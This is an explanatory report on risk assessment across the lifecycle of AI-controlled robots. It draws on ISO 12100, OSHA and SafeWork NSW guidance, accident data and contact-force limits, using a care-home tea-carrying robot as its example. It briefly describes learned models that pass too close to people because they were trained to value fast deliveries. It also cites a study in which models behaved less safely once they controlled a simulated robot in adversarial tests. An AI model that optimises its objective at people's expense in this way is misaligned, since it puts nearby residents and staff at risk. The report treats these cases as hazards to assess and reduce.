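# Risk assessment for AI robots across their whole life: human safety and human oversight together

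## What an AI robot is and what a risk assessment does

An AI robot is a machine that senses, decides and moves in the physical world, with a learned model making at least some of the decisions. A learned model is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer, as in conventional control software. A risk assessment is a documented process of identifying how a machine could hurt people, estimating how severe and how likely each injury would be, and judging whether that risk is acceptable. The usual procedure comes from the international standard ISO 12100, which is older than AI robots, but most of it applies to them.

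The familiar industrial robot is an arm on a fixed base behind a fence. Most robots in use are still single-purpose industrial machines, around 5 million of them, according to *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026). OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, describes how to keep people safe around such machines in *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for its inspectors. Fences or sensors keep workers out while the arm runs automatically. Its movements are predictable as long as the workpiece and the surroundings stay the same. When a programmer has to stand within reach, the arm may move at no more than 250 millimetres per second, and only while the programmer holds a switch in its middle position.

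Some factories already use robots without safety fences. OSHA also covers collaborative robots, which work directly with people, and mobile robots, which find their own way around a building. A learned model makes a robot unpredictable because the robot's next movement depends on how the model processes a camera image and a spoken sentence, which nobody can look up in a program. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, place these machines where classical robots, which have bodies but little autonomy, overlap with AI agents, which can plan but usually have no body. They admit that the term "embodied AI" is partly marketing and that the field grew out of ordinary robotics. One of their examples of an accident is a humanoid that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table, which can happen even when every motor and sensor is working perfectly.

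### What these robots could do at the end of 2026

On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a model that turns images and instructions into movements. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, called it the company's most capable such model. It had already been tested on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that a humanoid robot there picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and sorted them into containers in the order the line needed, with a 96% success rate. DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts or the length of the trial, so it is hard to know how reliable the 96% figure is.

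General-purpose language models can now control robots too. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) had each model practise with a simulated humanoid and then attempt ten household and industrial tasks in rooms it had not seen. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Results varied widely by task. In every navigation episode, every model walked the robot to its goal without moving a package. But across 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine.

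Such results go out of date quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from a company that evaluates robot models, tracks five benchmarks. By November 2026, most tasks on real robots were still unsolved, but the best system succeeded in at least four out of five attempts on 43% of the benchmarks' tasks, up from 25% three months earlier and 17% a year before that.

Success rates are a poor guide to danger. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot which acts as intended 99% of the time, and makes 10,000 movements a day, makes 100 mistakes a day. Most of them might be harmless, but the percentage doesn't show which. An attempt that counts as a success can also be dangerous. When Artificial Analysis tested robots on pouring water through a coffee dripper, an attempt counted as a full success with up to 5% of the water spilled. That is a sensible rule for a benchmark,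 but 5% of a 200-millilitre pour is 10 millilitres, about two teaspoons, which is enough to burn somebody's hand if the water is near boiling point. Models can also behave less safely when they have a body to control. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) found in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* that models that were nearly always safe in written scenarios were much less safe when they controlled a simulated robot in tests designed to bring out failures.

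### A robot in a care home

A care home might use a robot to fetch and carry things. The robot has wheels, one arm and a top speed of 1.0 metre per second. That is slower than most healthy adults walk, but four times the speed that OSHA allows an industrial arm when a programmer is within reach. The robot takes spoken instructions. When someone asks for tea, a learned model plans the trip to the kitchen, the grasp, the return trip and the handover. A separate safety controller can stop the robot whatever the learned model has planned.

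Residents are closest to the robot and the least able to get out of its way. Some use walking frames, some hear badly, and some forget from one day to the next what the robot is. Visitors are bystanders, meaning people near the robot who neither operate it nor have any training for it. Care staff work beside it for a whole shift, usually while doing other tasks. Maintenance workers open it up and sometimes need it powered while their hands are inside. A remote supervisor watches several robots at once from elsewhere and can intervene over a network, but knows only what the cameras and the connection convey about the corridor.

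Before choosing a collaborative robot, OSHA suggests asking whether a person's presence is integral to the job and whether the person and the robot have to share a workspace. For a robot that hands people cups of tea, the answer to both is yes, so it can't be fenced off from them.

### Hazard, harm and risk

A hazard is a possible source of harm. The hot tea is a hazard even while it stands in the kitchen with nobody near. A hazardous situation arises when someone is exposed to the hazard, as when the robot carries the cup past a resident in an armchair. If the cup then tips and scalds the resident, the scald is the harm. Risk combines how severe that harm would be with how likely it is. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the home puts lids on the cups and lets the tea cool first, since lids come off and staff forget to wait.

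These distinctions matter because they help identify different ways to reduce risk. Serving cooler tea reduces the hazard, and routing the robot away from the armchairs prevents the hazardous situation. A lid makes a spill less likely but leaves the tea just as hot.

### The procedure, step by step

The assessment in the 2010 edition of ISO 12100 starts with the limits of the machine: what it is for, who will use it, where it will move and how long it should last. The limits must also cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use the maker did not intend but could expect from ordinary human behaviour, such as a resident leaning on a care-home robot's arm to stand up or a visiting grandchild trying to ride on it. Limits are harder to set for a robot that takes spoken instructions than for a welding robot, whose programs somebody can list. People can ask the care-home robot for anything,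 so the assessors have to decide which requests it should carry out and what it should do with the others.

Next the assessors look for hazards. OSHA recommends that a team including the workers concerned first list the tasks, then write the hazards beside each one. The list should cover routine tasks such as cleaning as well as production. In one accident in the manual, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. With the reflector clean, the sensor signalled that the way was clear, and the robot resumed its programmed path and struck the worker. *Guidelines for Safe Collaborative Robot Design and Implementation* (2022), from the New South Wales workplace regulator, SafeWork NSW, gives similar advice. The hazards and tasks it says to consider include cleaning, unexpected starts, people approaching from any direction and control system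 failures.

The next step is risk estimation. ISO 12100 breaks the likelihood of harm into three parts: how much people are exposed to the hazard, how often the dangerous event occurs, and whether the person can avoid or limit the harm. In the tea example, staff can count the robot's trips past occupied armchairs. Until the robot has worked in that building, it is much harder to know how often its learned model will tip a cup. A nurse can jump back from a spill but a resident in a wheelchair probably cannot, so the same spill carries a higher risk for the resident.

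Many assessors put severity and probability into a small table. ISO 12100 does not prescribe one, but a typical version looks like this:

| Severity of harm | Unlikely | Possible | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight, such as a bruise or reddened skin | Low | Low | Medium |
| Serious, such as a deep burn or a fracture | Medium | High | High |
| Permanent injury or death | High | High | Very high |

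Very hot tea in an open cup belongs in the middle of the risk table, where the risk is high. With a lid and cooler tea, it moves to the top left, where the risk is lower. SafeWork NSW uses numbers for the same purpose. The assessor scores severity, likelihood and the difficulty of detecting the fault in advance from 1 to 3 each, then multiplies the three scores. Such tables and scores don't show how uncertain the underlying estimates are, and they can give quite different dangers the same result. In SafeWork NSW's worked example, a collision that would not cause severe injury scores 18, and so does a sharp-edged tool that probably would.

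Risk evaluation means deciding whether the risk is acceptable as it stands, and no calculation can settle this. The SafeWork NSW guide refers to a level "acceptable by management", but in a care home the residents are also exposed to the risk. The guide notes that workers have a legal right to be consulted. Residents are not workers, so the home has to make a point of asking them or their families.

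If the risk is too high, the assessors reduce it and then repeat the steps, because a protective measure can create a new hazard. Suppose the robot is carrying hot tea in an open mug 8 centimetres wide, and its safety controller stops it within 10 centimetres when someone steps in front of it. Stopping from 1.0 metre per second in that distance requires a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity. The surface of the tea then tilts by about 27 degrees and rises 2 centimetres up the front side of the mug, even before the tea starts to slosh. The stop prevents a collision but throws hot tea at the person. A gentler stop spills less but needs more room. A lid helps in both cases, but the assessors only see how important it is when they repeat the assessment.

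### The order of risk reduction

ISO 12100 puts protective measures in a fixed order. Safer design comes first, such as cooler tea, a cup that is hard to tip, or motors too weak to drive the robot faster than it needs to go. Guards and safety functions come second. A safety function is an automatic function, such as slowing down and stopping when a person comes too close, whose failure would raise the risk. Information and training come last and address the remaining risk.

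The order reflects how much has to go right each time for a measure to work. Serving cooler tea reduces the risk of burns even on a night shift with two staff off sick. A safety function protects people only if its sensors detect them and the controller responds in time. A warning has to reach everyone who might be hurt, and they have to understand it and remember it at the right moment, which many residents and newly arrived visitors can't do. A remote supervisor's attention has similar limits. A cup that falls from a height of 0.8 metres hits the floor in 0.4 seconds, too quickly for someone watching several robots on a screen to intervene.

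As OSHA explains, the order also places most of the work on the manufacturer and the company that installs the robot, and the rest on the employer. A manufacturer who skips to the last step and prints a warning in the manual leaves the problem to the care home, which can do the least about the machine.

Some measures do not clearly belong to one step. SafeWork NSW classes reduced speed, with limits on power and force, as an administrative control, close to the bottom of its list. OSHA treats speed limits as safety functions and calls for a monitoring function wherever people rely on a speed for protection. OSHA's approach is better because the classification should depend on how the limit works. If the care-home robot's motors cannot exceed 1.0 metre per second, the limit is part of the design. If the safety controller measures the speed and stops the robot when it goes over, the limit is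 a safety function. An instruction to the learned model to drive slowly near residents is weaker than either because it works only if the model follows it.

### Who does what

Three parties share the work. The manufacturer makes the robot, the integrator fits it into a particular site, and the deployer runs it there. One company can have more than one of these roles.

Only the manufacturer can change the design, and usually only the manufacturer knows what data the learned model was trained on and where it performed badly in tests. The 2012 American robot standard that OSHA relies on requires the manufacturer to supply information on safe operation and maintenance with the robot. OSHA makes the integrator, who knows the building, responsible for completing a documented risk assessment before the robot goes into service and for giving the results to the employer. Two identical robots need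 separate assessments, since one may work next to a wall and the other next to a walkway. In the care home, the integrator should notice that the route from the kitchen passes a row of armchairs.

The deployer, here the care home, checks that the installation does what the integrator promised, trains the staff and keeps the robot in the condition that the assessment assumed. According to OSHA, this includes periodically testing how quickly the robot stops and checking whether anyone has altered the safety settings. The home can check the settings quickly with a checksum, a short code computed from them that changes when they change. The checksum would not reveal a new version of the learned model, so the home also depends on the manufacturer to announce updates.

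OSHA wrote its manual to protect workers, and it hardly covers residents and visitors. A care home could follow the manual exactly and train every nurse, yet still have no plan for protecting its residents. The home also can't assume that the integrator has made one. If the home sets up the robot itself to save money, it is the integrator and is responsible for the risk assessment.

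## Why the assessment should cover the robot's whole life

The manufacturer, the integrator and the care home each do their part of the risk assessment at different times, sometimes years apart, and the robot and its surroundings change in between. The table divides the robot's lifecycle, from the first idea to disposal, into twelve stages and gives one hazard for each, using the care-home robot as the example.

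| Stage | Example of a hazard |
|---|---|
| Concept | The manufacturer decides that the robot will hand hot drinks directly to people, including people with a weak grip |
| Data collection | A worker who guides the arm through failed handovers, to record them, stands within its reach |
| Training | The model gets rewards for fast deliveries and learns to pass close to people |
| Hardware design | The gripper has no temperature sensor, so the robot can't tell hot tea from cold |
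| Integration | The integrator puts the charging station beside a fire exit, and the parked robot blocks it |
| Commissioning | A tester steps in front of the robot to try out a sensor that nobody has connected properly |
| Use | Residents start leaning on the arm to stand up |
| Maintenance | A technician pulls a napkin out of a wheel, and the robot drives off over the technician's fingers |
| Software update | A new version of the model grips paper cups harder and squeezes the tea out |
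| Change of task or site | The home moves the robot to a floor with a ramp, where it takes longer to stop |
| Resale | The buyer gets the robot without its manual and with a map of the old building |
| Disposal | A scrap worker crushes a charged battery, which catches fire |

Some of these hazards, like the battery, hurt people during the stage in which they arise. Others take longer to cause harm. If an engineer leaves out the temperature sensor, a resident may be burned by a scalding cup two years later.

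Existing guides cover part of this list. OSHA recommends a documented risk assessment at each stage of design, manufacturing, integration, operation and maintenance. SafeWork NSW covers much the same stages, and its form also includes the date when the robot will probably leave service. Neither guide treats data collection or training as a stage.

The argument for covering the whole lifecycle has four premises:

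- Hazards enter at every stage.
- Risk belongs to the robot in use, and use changes.
- People can only check some early assumptions later.
- The people who know the robot come and go, so somebody has to write down what they know.

### When people get hurt

Accident records show that robots hurt many people outside normal operation. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths by searching a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then reading each description to confirm that a robot was involved. In at least 24 of the deaths (59%), someone was doing maintenance on the robot. The descriptions specify the kind of maintenance in 17 cases, 12 of which involved unjamming, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

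*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) sorted 369 accidents that injured robot operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019. Maintenance accounted for 43% and installation or preparation for 11%. The other 46% happened during operation, but mostly while people were dealing with something abnormal, such as removing a foreign object without stopping the robot properly. Layne counted unjamming as maintenance, so the two studies agree more than it appears from their percentages. OSHA cites older studies from Sweden and Japan that also found many accidents happened during programming, testing, set-up and repair.

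The exact shares are uncertain. Layne treats 59% as a minimum because some descriptions were too short to mention maintenance. The share rose from 42% in the first half of the period to 73% in the second, but the descriptions also became more detailed, so maintenance may not have become more dangerous. The number of deaths also depends on how researchers count them. EHS Today reported that NIOSH, the US workplace safety research institute where Layne works, had earlier counted at least 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. That is 20 more than Layne found over a longer period. The lack of an agreed definition of a robot may explain some of the gap.

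These studies mostly concern older industrial robots, and the shares probably don't carry over to a care home. Maintenance is one of the few times anyone comes near a robot that works behind a fence. A care-home robot has people around it all day, so ordinary use will probably cause a larger share of the injuries. Maintenance could still be the most dangerous activity per hour. If it took up 5% of the time people spent within reach of a robot and accounted for 59% of the deaths, an hour of maintenance would be about 27 times as deadly as an hour of anything else. Layne had no data on hours, so the real ratio is unknown.

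Accident records also show when someone got hurt, which may be long after the hazard was introduced. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2015 death at a water bottling company. A driverless forklift had stopped and sounded an alarm because its sensors detected an object. A worker apparently bent or knelt where the sensors couldn't detect a person and tried to remove a piece of plastic from the forks without pressing the emergency stop. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift restarted automatically and the raised forks came down. A table of accidents by stage would list this death under maintenance or operation, but the automatic restart was a design decision.

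### What the records show about newer robots

There is much less information about newer robots. Schoonover and colleagues noted in 2019 that injury databases had no standard codes for robots, which made accidents hard to find. For *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) had three reviewers read the description of each possible case and identified 1,076 claims. Fixed-base robots accounted for 937 of these and mobile robots for only 64. Health care and social assistance, the sector closest to a care home, had 12 claims in twenty years.

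Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in the severe injury reports that OSHA received from 2015 to 2022, and 23 of them involved mobile robots. The mobile robots mainly broke people's legs and feet, while stationary robots mainly amputated fingers and fractured heads and torsos. A robot with both wheels and an arm could plausibly cause either kind of injury.

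Neither Layne nor Suresh and colleagues recorded whether a learned model was controlling the robot, so their counts can't show how often robots like the one in the care home hurt people, or at which stage.

### Decisions before the robot reaches the building

Workplace accident records contain almost nothing about data collection or training, so the case for including those stages rests on reasoning. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) argue that engineers cannot build a capable robot first and make it safe afterwards. They identify the safety decisions at each stage of developing a robot that can do many different tasks.

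The earliest decisions concern training data. Most teams collect recordings of experts succeeding at a task. Those recordings might include thousands of examples of cups arriving safely and none of a cup starting to tip. Recordings of failures would help, but making them may put people in danger. Data collectors can also have an incentive to produce as many recordings as possible, whatever their quality.

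Engineers next decide how to structure the software. They often separate a planner, which works out what to do, from a controller, which moves the motors. This makes each part easier to check, but a mismatch in timing between them can cause dangerous behaviour that neither part would produce alone. If the care-home robot is moving at 1.0 metre per second and its planner takes half a second to process a camera image, the robot will have travelled 50 centimetres by the time the plan is ready. Engineers also decide what the robot keeps in memory, which affects safety too. If it has no record that somebody loosened the lid of a container, it may pick the container up by the lid.

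During training, trials with a real robot are expensive and can be dangerous, and the events that matter most rarely occur in them. Simulated trials don't injure anyone, but a simulator built from recordings is poor at predicting events unlike those recorded. The robot will therefore meet unfamiliar situations after training, and engineers have to decide how it should recognise them and when it should ask a person for help. If it asks too often, the people answering can't keep up.

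Hardware limits all of this, because software can't respond to what the sensors don't detect. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a robot with no sense of smell, which can't tell that milk has gone off before serving it.

The paper is an argument and a research agenda, and it doesn't measure how many injuries each decision causes. It is convincing about the early stages because some early decisions are very hard to correct later. If the gripper has no temperature sensor, the care home can ban hot drinks or have staff check every cup, but it can't train the robot to feel heat. The paper is less helpful about what happens once the robot is in service. Sinha and colleagues call for continuous evaluation, but their stages leave out maintenance, resale and disposal. An assessment of the whole lifecycle has to combine their stages with those OSHA and SafeWork NSW already cover.

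### Use changes after the robot arrives

The risk from a robot depends partly on its surroundings. To stop within 10 centimetres, the care-home robot needs a coefficient of friction of at least 0.51 between its wheels and the floor. If the cleaners switch to a floor polish that lowers the coefficient to 0.25, the robot can brake only about half as hard, and its stopping distance doubles to 20 centimetres. The distance in the assessment is then wrong, even though the robot itself hasn't changed.

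The people around the robot also change. A resident who walked unaided in spring may need a walking frame by autumn. Staff who kept well clear of the robot in its first week may squeeze past it a month later. According to OSHA, the most common human error around robots is overfamiliarity, where people get so used to the machine that they put themselves in dangerous positions.

Even a repair can affect how well a learned model performs. In *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) expect small differences between training and deployment in any physical system, because of signal noise, manufacturing tolerances and recalibration. They warn that even minor differences in the data can greatly affect a model's performance. For example, when a technician replaces a camera with one of the same type, the model receives slightly different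 images, even though the work may seem like routine maintenance.

Manufacturers can reasonably object that they can't foresee every use, least of all for a robot that takes spoken instructions, and Sinha and colleagues accept that no training will cover every situation. This is a reason to continue the assessment after the sale, when the care home can see what people actually do. If night staff start asking the robot to hold a heavy door open with its arm, the home may notice within days. The manufacturer doesn't have to predict that request, but it does have to state how much force the arm can take and act on reports from the home. The objection is stronger as an argument about responsibility, since it would be unfair to blame the manufacturer for every later use. It also points to a gap, because the assessors may never hear about a request that someone makes once, at three in the morning.

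### Checking early assumptions, and what it costs

Engineers can check some assumptions before the robot leaves the factory, such as how quickly it stops on a given floor, but assumptions about rare events are harder to check. Suppose one assumption is that the robot spills at most one cup in 10,000 trips. To be 95% confident of that, engineers would need to see about 30,000 trips in a row without a spill. At 40 trips a day, one home would take two years to record that many. The manufacturer could pool records from 100 similar homes and reach that number in about eight days, although the pooled figure might hide a higher spill rate in one building with an awkward doorstep. Simulation is faster, but its results are only as good as the match between the simulation and the building. Sinha and colleagues therefore want evaluation to continue during deployment, as is standard for self-driving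 cars.

Repeated assessment takes staff time, and it could cost a care home more than it saves if it prevents only a typical injury. The median claim in Ohio cost $532. If four people each spend four hours on a reassessment and their time costs $40 an hour, the meeting costs $640. But six claims for permanent total disability cost an average of about $678,000 each and made up 49% of the total cost. The meeting would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of one such injury by about one in a thousand. The claims cover medical care and lost wages but not pain, and they exclude care-home residents because residents are not employees.

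It is harder to show that a reassessment lowers the chance by that much. Robot-related claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the twenty years. New robot safety standards came out during that time, and Suresh and colleagues think the standards may have helped. But the researchers couldn't calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers, and robot technology also improved over the same period.

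The cost objection is strongest against repeating the entire assessment after every change, but assessors can limit their review to the parts that a change affects. A new floor polish, for example, affects the robot's stopping distance and therefore the risk of collisions and spilled tea, but it doesn't require a new review of the battery.

### Passing on what people know

Over a robot's life, the engineer who chose the gripper may leave the company, the integrator moves on to other buildings, and the care staff change jobs. A second-hand buyer may never meet any of them. In the forklift accident, the manufacturer knew that people had to press the emergency stop before removing an obstacle. The investigators recommended that employers copy such requirements into their written procedures and train workers to follow them.

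Temporary workers are a particular concern because they often don't know the workplace and have had little safety training. In Ohio, 114 of the 1,076 robot-related claims came from the temporary help industry. A care home that relies on agency nurses has the same problem, because a different nurse may be on duty every night.

Written records don't solve this if people fill them in only as a formality. South Korea requires a risk assessment before people work with robots, yet Lee and colleagues counted between 27 and 49 accidents a year. They also examined three assessments of robot work at large electronics manufacturers. The assessments listed 70 hazards in total, 46 of them mechanical. No assessment considered personal factors such as whether a worker was physically and mentally able to do the task, although Lee and colleagues concluded that psychological and personal factors contributed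 to two-thirds of the injuries in their accident data.

The Korean study had no comparison group of workplaces without risk assessments, so its figures don't show that the assessments were useless. The category "personal factors" is also ambiguous, because a worker who reaches into a running machine may be careless or may be under pressure to restart production, and OSHA lists time pressure as a source of hazards. Still, the study supports OSHA's warning that a risk assessment is not enough by itself.

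A record is less likely to become a formality if the people near the robot can use it. A new night nurse can't do much with an entry like "burn risk: low", but can follow one like "the robot carries tea only in cups with lids; if the lids run out, staff carry the tea" on the first shift. The home can also check whether the second entry is being followed, since anyone can see whether the cups have lids.

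### An overnight update

If the manufacturer installs a new version of the learned model while the residents are asleep, the old assessment may no longer apply, even though the robot still has the same motors, brakes, sensors and safety controller.

Part of the original assessment still holds after the model is updated. The robot still can't exceed 1.0 metre per second, and its arm is just as heavy. But everything that depends on the model's choices needs to be assessed again, including the route, the grip on the cup and the response to an unclear request. Unchanged safety functions can also have different effects. Suppose the safety controller stops the robot whenever someone is within 80 centimetres. The old version of the model kept 1.2 metres away from the armchairs and rarely triggered a stop. The new version saves a few seconds by passing at 70 centimetres, so it triggers a protective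 stop at nearly every occupied chair. Each stop can spill tea on a resident, even though the safety function is working as the engineers intended.

The update also weakens the evidence from past use. With a new version every month, the home collects only about 1,200 trips on each. Even if none of those trips ends in a spill, they only rule out spill rates above roughly 1 in 400, which is far above the 1 in 10,000 in the assessment. Earlier trips are still useful evidence if the new version is similar to the old one, but the home needs the manufacturer to show how similar it is.

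The Texas Department of Insurance advises employers to assess risk both before and after updating any robotic system. The home doesn't have to redo the whole assessment each time. The manufacturer can test the new version and send the home a list of what changed. The home can then review the entries that depend on the model, run a few trips with cold water while someone watches, and keep the old version available in case something goes wrong. Early afternoon would be a better time to update than overnight, because after an overnight update the new version makes its first deliveries at breakfast, when the corridors are full.

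The home can't refuse all updates, because some close security holes. If an attacker could use such a hole to send the robot commands, waiting a month for a full reassessment might be more dangerous than installing the update early after a quick check. The home could take the robot out of service until the reassessment is complete, which is safer than either option if staff have time to carry the tea themselves.

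### A cloud service that closes

Many AI models for robots are too large to run on the robot itself, as Sinha and colleagues note, so the robot relies on computers in a data centre. If the care-home robot works this way and its manufacturer goes bankrupt, the robot loses the model that plans its actions, even though it has no mechanical fault.

If the service ends without warning, the robot may be in the middle of a trip. If it waits two seconds for a reply before treating the connection as lost, it travels 2 metres in that time at full speed. The onboard safety controller can still stop it, but it may stop in a doorway with a cup of hot tea in its gripper. This is not a safe state (one in which the robot can remain without endangering anyone), because residents have to squeeze past it. The remote supervisor may lose contact at the same moment if the camera images travel through the same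 service. A simple routine stored on the robot could have it put the cup on its own tray and park by the wall. The manufacturer has to build that routine before selling the robot, because nobody will be there to add it after a bankruptcy.

With a few months' notice, the home has more choices. It might connect the robot to another company's model, but nobody has tested that model with this arm and these brakes. Whoever connects it takes on much of the manufacturer's work, probably without the manufacturer's design records. The old assessment would still be useful for the hardware, but the parts about the robot's behaviour would need new evidence. The home could also sell the robot, but the buyer would face the same problem with even less information.

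Removing the robot also creates risks. After two years, the home may have one fewer person on the night shift because the robot does the fetching. Once it is gone, the remaining staff have to make its 40 trips a day themselves, and residents who need help standing up may wait longer or try to manage alone. The home also has to erase the robot's maps and any camera recordings, and find someone who can dispose of the battery safely.

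A closure like this is foreseeable when the home buys the robot, so the first assessment can cover it. The purchase contract can require a notice period and a copy of the design records, held by a third party in case the manufacturer fails. A bankrupt company may not honour the notice period, so the home also needs a plan for running a shift without the robot, and staff should test that plan while the robot still works.

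## Injury from contact, movement and falls

A robot can become hazardous in many ways over its life, but it can physically injure people in only a few. It can hit them, crush them against something or drop things on them, and some robots can fall on them. To prevent collisions and crushing, engineers mainly keep the robot away from people or limit its force.

### How robots injure people

When a robot hits someone who is free to move, the contact is usually over in a fraction of a second. Crushing is more dangerous because the person has a wall, a table or another machine behind them and can't move away. OSHA describes an accident in which a worker walked into the area of a robot that was running automatically and was pinned between the back of its arm and a post called a "safety pole". OSHA lists the position of the post as a possible cause because it created the crushing hazard.

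A protective stop can leave a person trapped, for example if the care-home robot is pressing a resident's hand against a table when the stop locks its joints. Either the robot has to back away by itself, or staff must be able to push the arm aside when the power is off.

Falling loads and robot arms can also injure people. OSHA mentions grippers that release parts and hydraulic arms that drop on workers when a line leaks. An object that falls 0.8 metres lands at about 4 metres per second, four times the care-home robot's top speed, so limiting the robot's speed does little to reduce the danger from dropped loads. A gripper that stays closed without power will hold its load when the battery fails, but it will also keep hold of a trapped finger. OSHA also warns that even a robot with a payload of 3 kilograms can have very dangerous applications. A light arm holding a kitchen knife would be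 one example.

### Keeping the robot at a distance

ISO/TS 15066 is a technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) lists the specification's four types of shared work. The robot can stand still while someone is in the shared space, be guided by hand, keep its distance from people, or limit its force so that contact doesn't injure them. The care-home robot mostly needs the last two, because it has to keep working while people move around it.

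The specification gives a formula for the protective separation distance, the distance at which the robot has to start braking to avoid hitting someone:

S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

The table works through it for the care-home robot, assuming that the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.4 seconds to stop.

| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sh | How far the person walks before the robot has stopped | 1.6 m/s × 0.5 s | 0.8 m |
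| Sr | How far the robot travels before it starts to brake | 1.0 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.1 m |
| Ss | The robot's braking distance | ½ × 1.0 m/s × 0.4 s | 0.2 m |
| C | How far a hand or arm can reach in before the sensor detects it | Allowance | 0.2 m |
| Zd + Zr | Errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | Allowance | 0.1 m |
| S | Separation distance | Sum | 1.4 m |

Engineers assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second when the robot can't measure how fast people are moving. Bricher and Müller note that this value rises to 2.0 metres per second when the person is less than half a metre away. The braking distance is calculated from half the robot's speed, on the simplifying assumption that the robot slows down steadily. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* makes the same assumption. For flat sensing fields such as light curtains, the intrusion allowance in millimetres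 is 8 × (d − 14), where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object that the sensor reliably detects. If d is 40, the allowance is 208 millimetres, close to the 0.2 metres in the table.

More than half of the 1.4 metres comes from the person's own walking, so reducing the stopping time helps a lot. The braking in this example is gentle. If the robot stopped within 10 centimetres instead of 20, it would need only 0.2 seconds, and the separation distance would fall to about 1.0 metre. Stopping that hard spills tea from an open mug, but a lid prevents this and so lets the robot work about 40 centimetres closer to people.

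A robot that stays 1.4 metres from everyone can't pass anybody in a corridor 2 metres wide. If it slows to 0.3 metres per second before it gets close, with the same braking force, the distance falls to 0.7 metres. Engineers could also use a shorter distance near the armchairs because seated residents rarely move towards the robot. For someone who stays still, the formula gives 0.6 metres. A fixed threshold of 80 centimetres, like the one in the overnight update example, would be enough at full speed only if nobody approached faster than 0.4 metres per second. That assumption might be reasonable beside the armchairs but not at a doorway.

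At full speed, every extra tenth of a second of sensing delay adds 26 centimetres to the separation distance, because the robot and the person are both still moving. Bricher and Müller measured the delay in a system that used learned models to find people in images from a depth camera. The robot's controller switched on a light bulb, and the researchers timed how long the system took to detect the light and slow the robot down. The slowest method added nearly 1.4 metres to the separation distance, counting only the person's walking, so its delay must have been almost 0.9 seconds. With that delay, the care-home robot would need a separation distance of about 3.5 metres. The researchers used a graphics card from 2018, so a newer system should be faster.

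Their camera also had trouble judging distance. At up to 4 metres, it could locate body parts to within about 15 centimetres, which is already a larger error than the table allows. At 6 metres, the error for some body parts was more than half a metre.

### Limiting the force

A robot can't keep its distance while handing someone a cup, so it has to move slowly enough, and push weakly enough, that contact doesn't hurt. Bricher and Müller combined both protections in a robot that worked at full speed while people were far away and slowed enough to meet the limits on contact force when someone came close. It finished a screwing task about 15% faster than a robot with an ordinary laser scanner, although the trial involved one person and ten repetitions.

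ISO/TS 15066 sets the limit for accidental contact at the onset of pain and allows no injuries, even slight ones. It gives separate limits for 29 places on the body. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) reports that some of these limits came from a study of 100 people, but most came from unverified data in older literature and are preliminary. The researchers therefore tested 112 volunteers at 28 places on the body.

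To imitate crushing, a machine pressed a small probe into the volunteer's body at 1 millimetre per second until the volunteer felt slight pain and used a switch to release it. To imitate collisions, a pendulum struck the same place slightly faster each time until the volunteer reported pain. The volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds so they wouldn't tense their muscles before a blow. The table shows some of the limits the researchers proposed. Ten newtons (N) is about the weight of a litre of water.

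| Body part | Crushing force | Collision force | Crushing pressure | Collision pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temple | 60 N | 90 N | 50 N/cm² | 70 N/cm² |
| Jaw muscle | 40 N | 70 N | 40 N/cm² | 50 N/cm² |
| Breastbone | 80 N | 110 N | 50 N/cm² | 80 N/cm² |
| Abdomen | 60 N | 90 N | 50 N/cm² | 60 N/cm² |
| Back of the hand | 150 N | 250 N | 170 N/cm² | 470 N/cm² |
| Thigh | 140 N | 200 N | 70 N/cm² | 160 N/cm² |
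| Shin | 150 N | 260 N | 130 N/cm² | 370 N/cm² |

The force limits are for blunt contact, and the researchers measured them with a soft disc 3 centimetres across. They measured the pressure limits, which are for harder, narrower contact, with a metal square 1.4 centimetres wide with rounded edges. A robot needs both limits because the same force hurts more on a smaller area. *Acceptance of Industrial Collaborative Robots by People With Disabilities in Sheltered Workshops* calculates that its robot arm could push with at most 31 newtons, or about 8 newtons per square centimetre over a contact area of 4 square centimetres. The limits it cites from ISO/TS 15066 for the face are 65 newtons and 110 newtons per square centimetre. If the contact area were only half a square centimetre, the pressure would be eight times as high but still within the limit.

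That calculation describes a steady push. In a collision, the force can peak before the robot has time to react, and Behrens and colleagues estimate the peak with a simple model:

F ≈ v × √(m × c)

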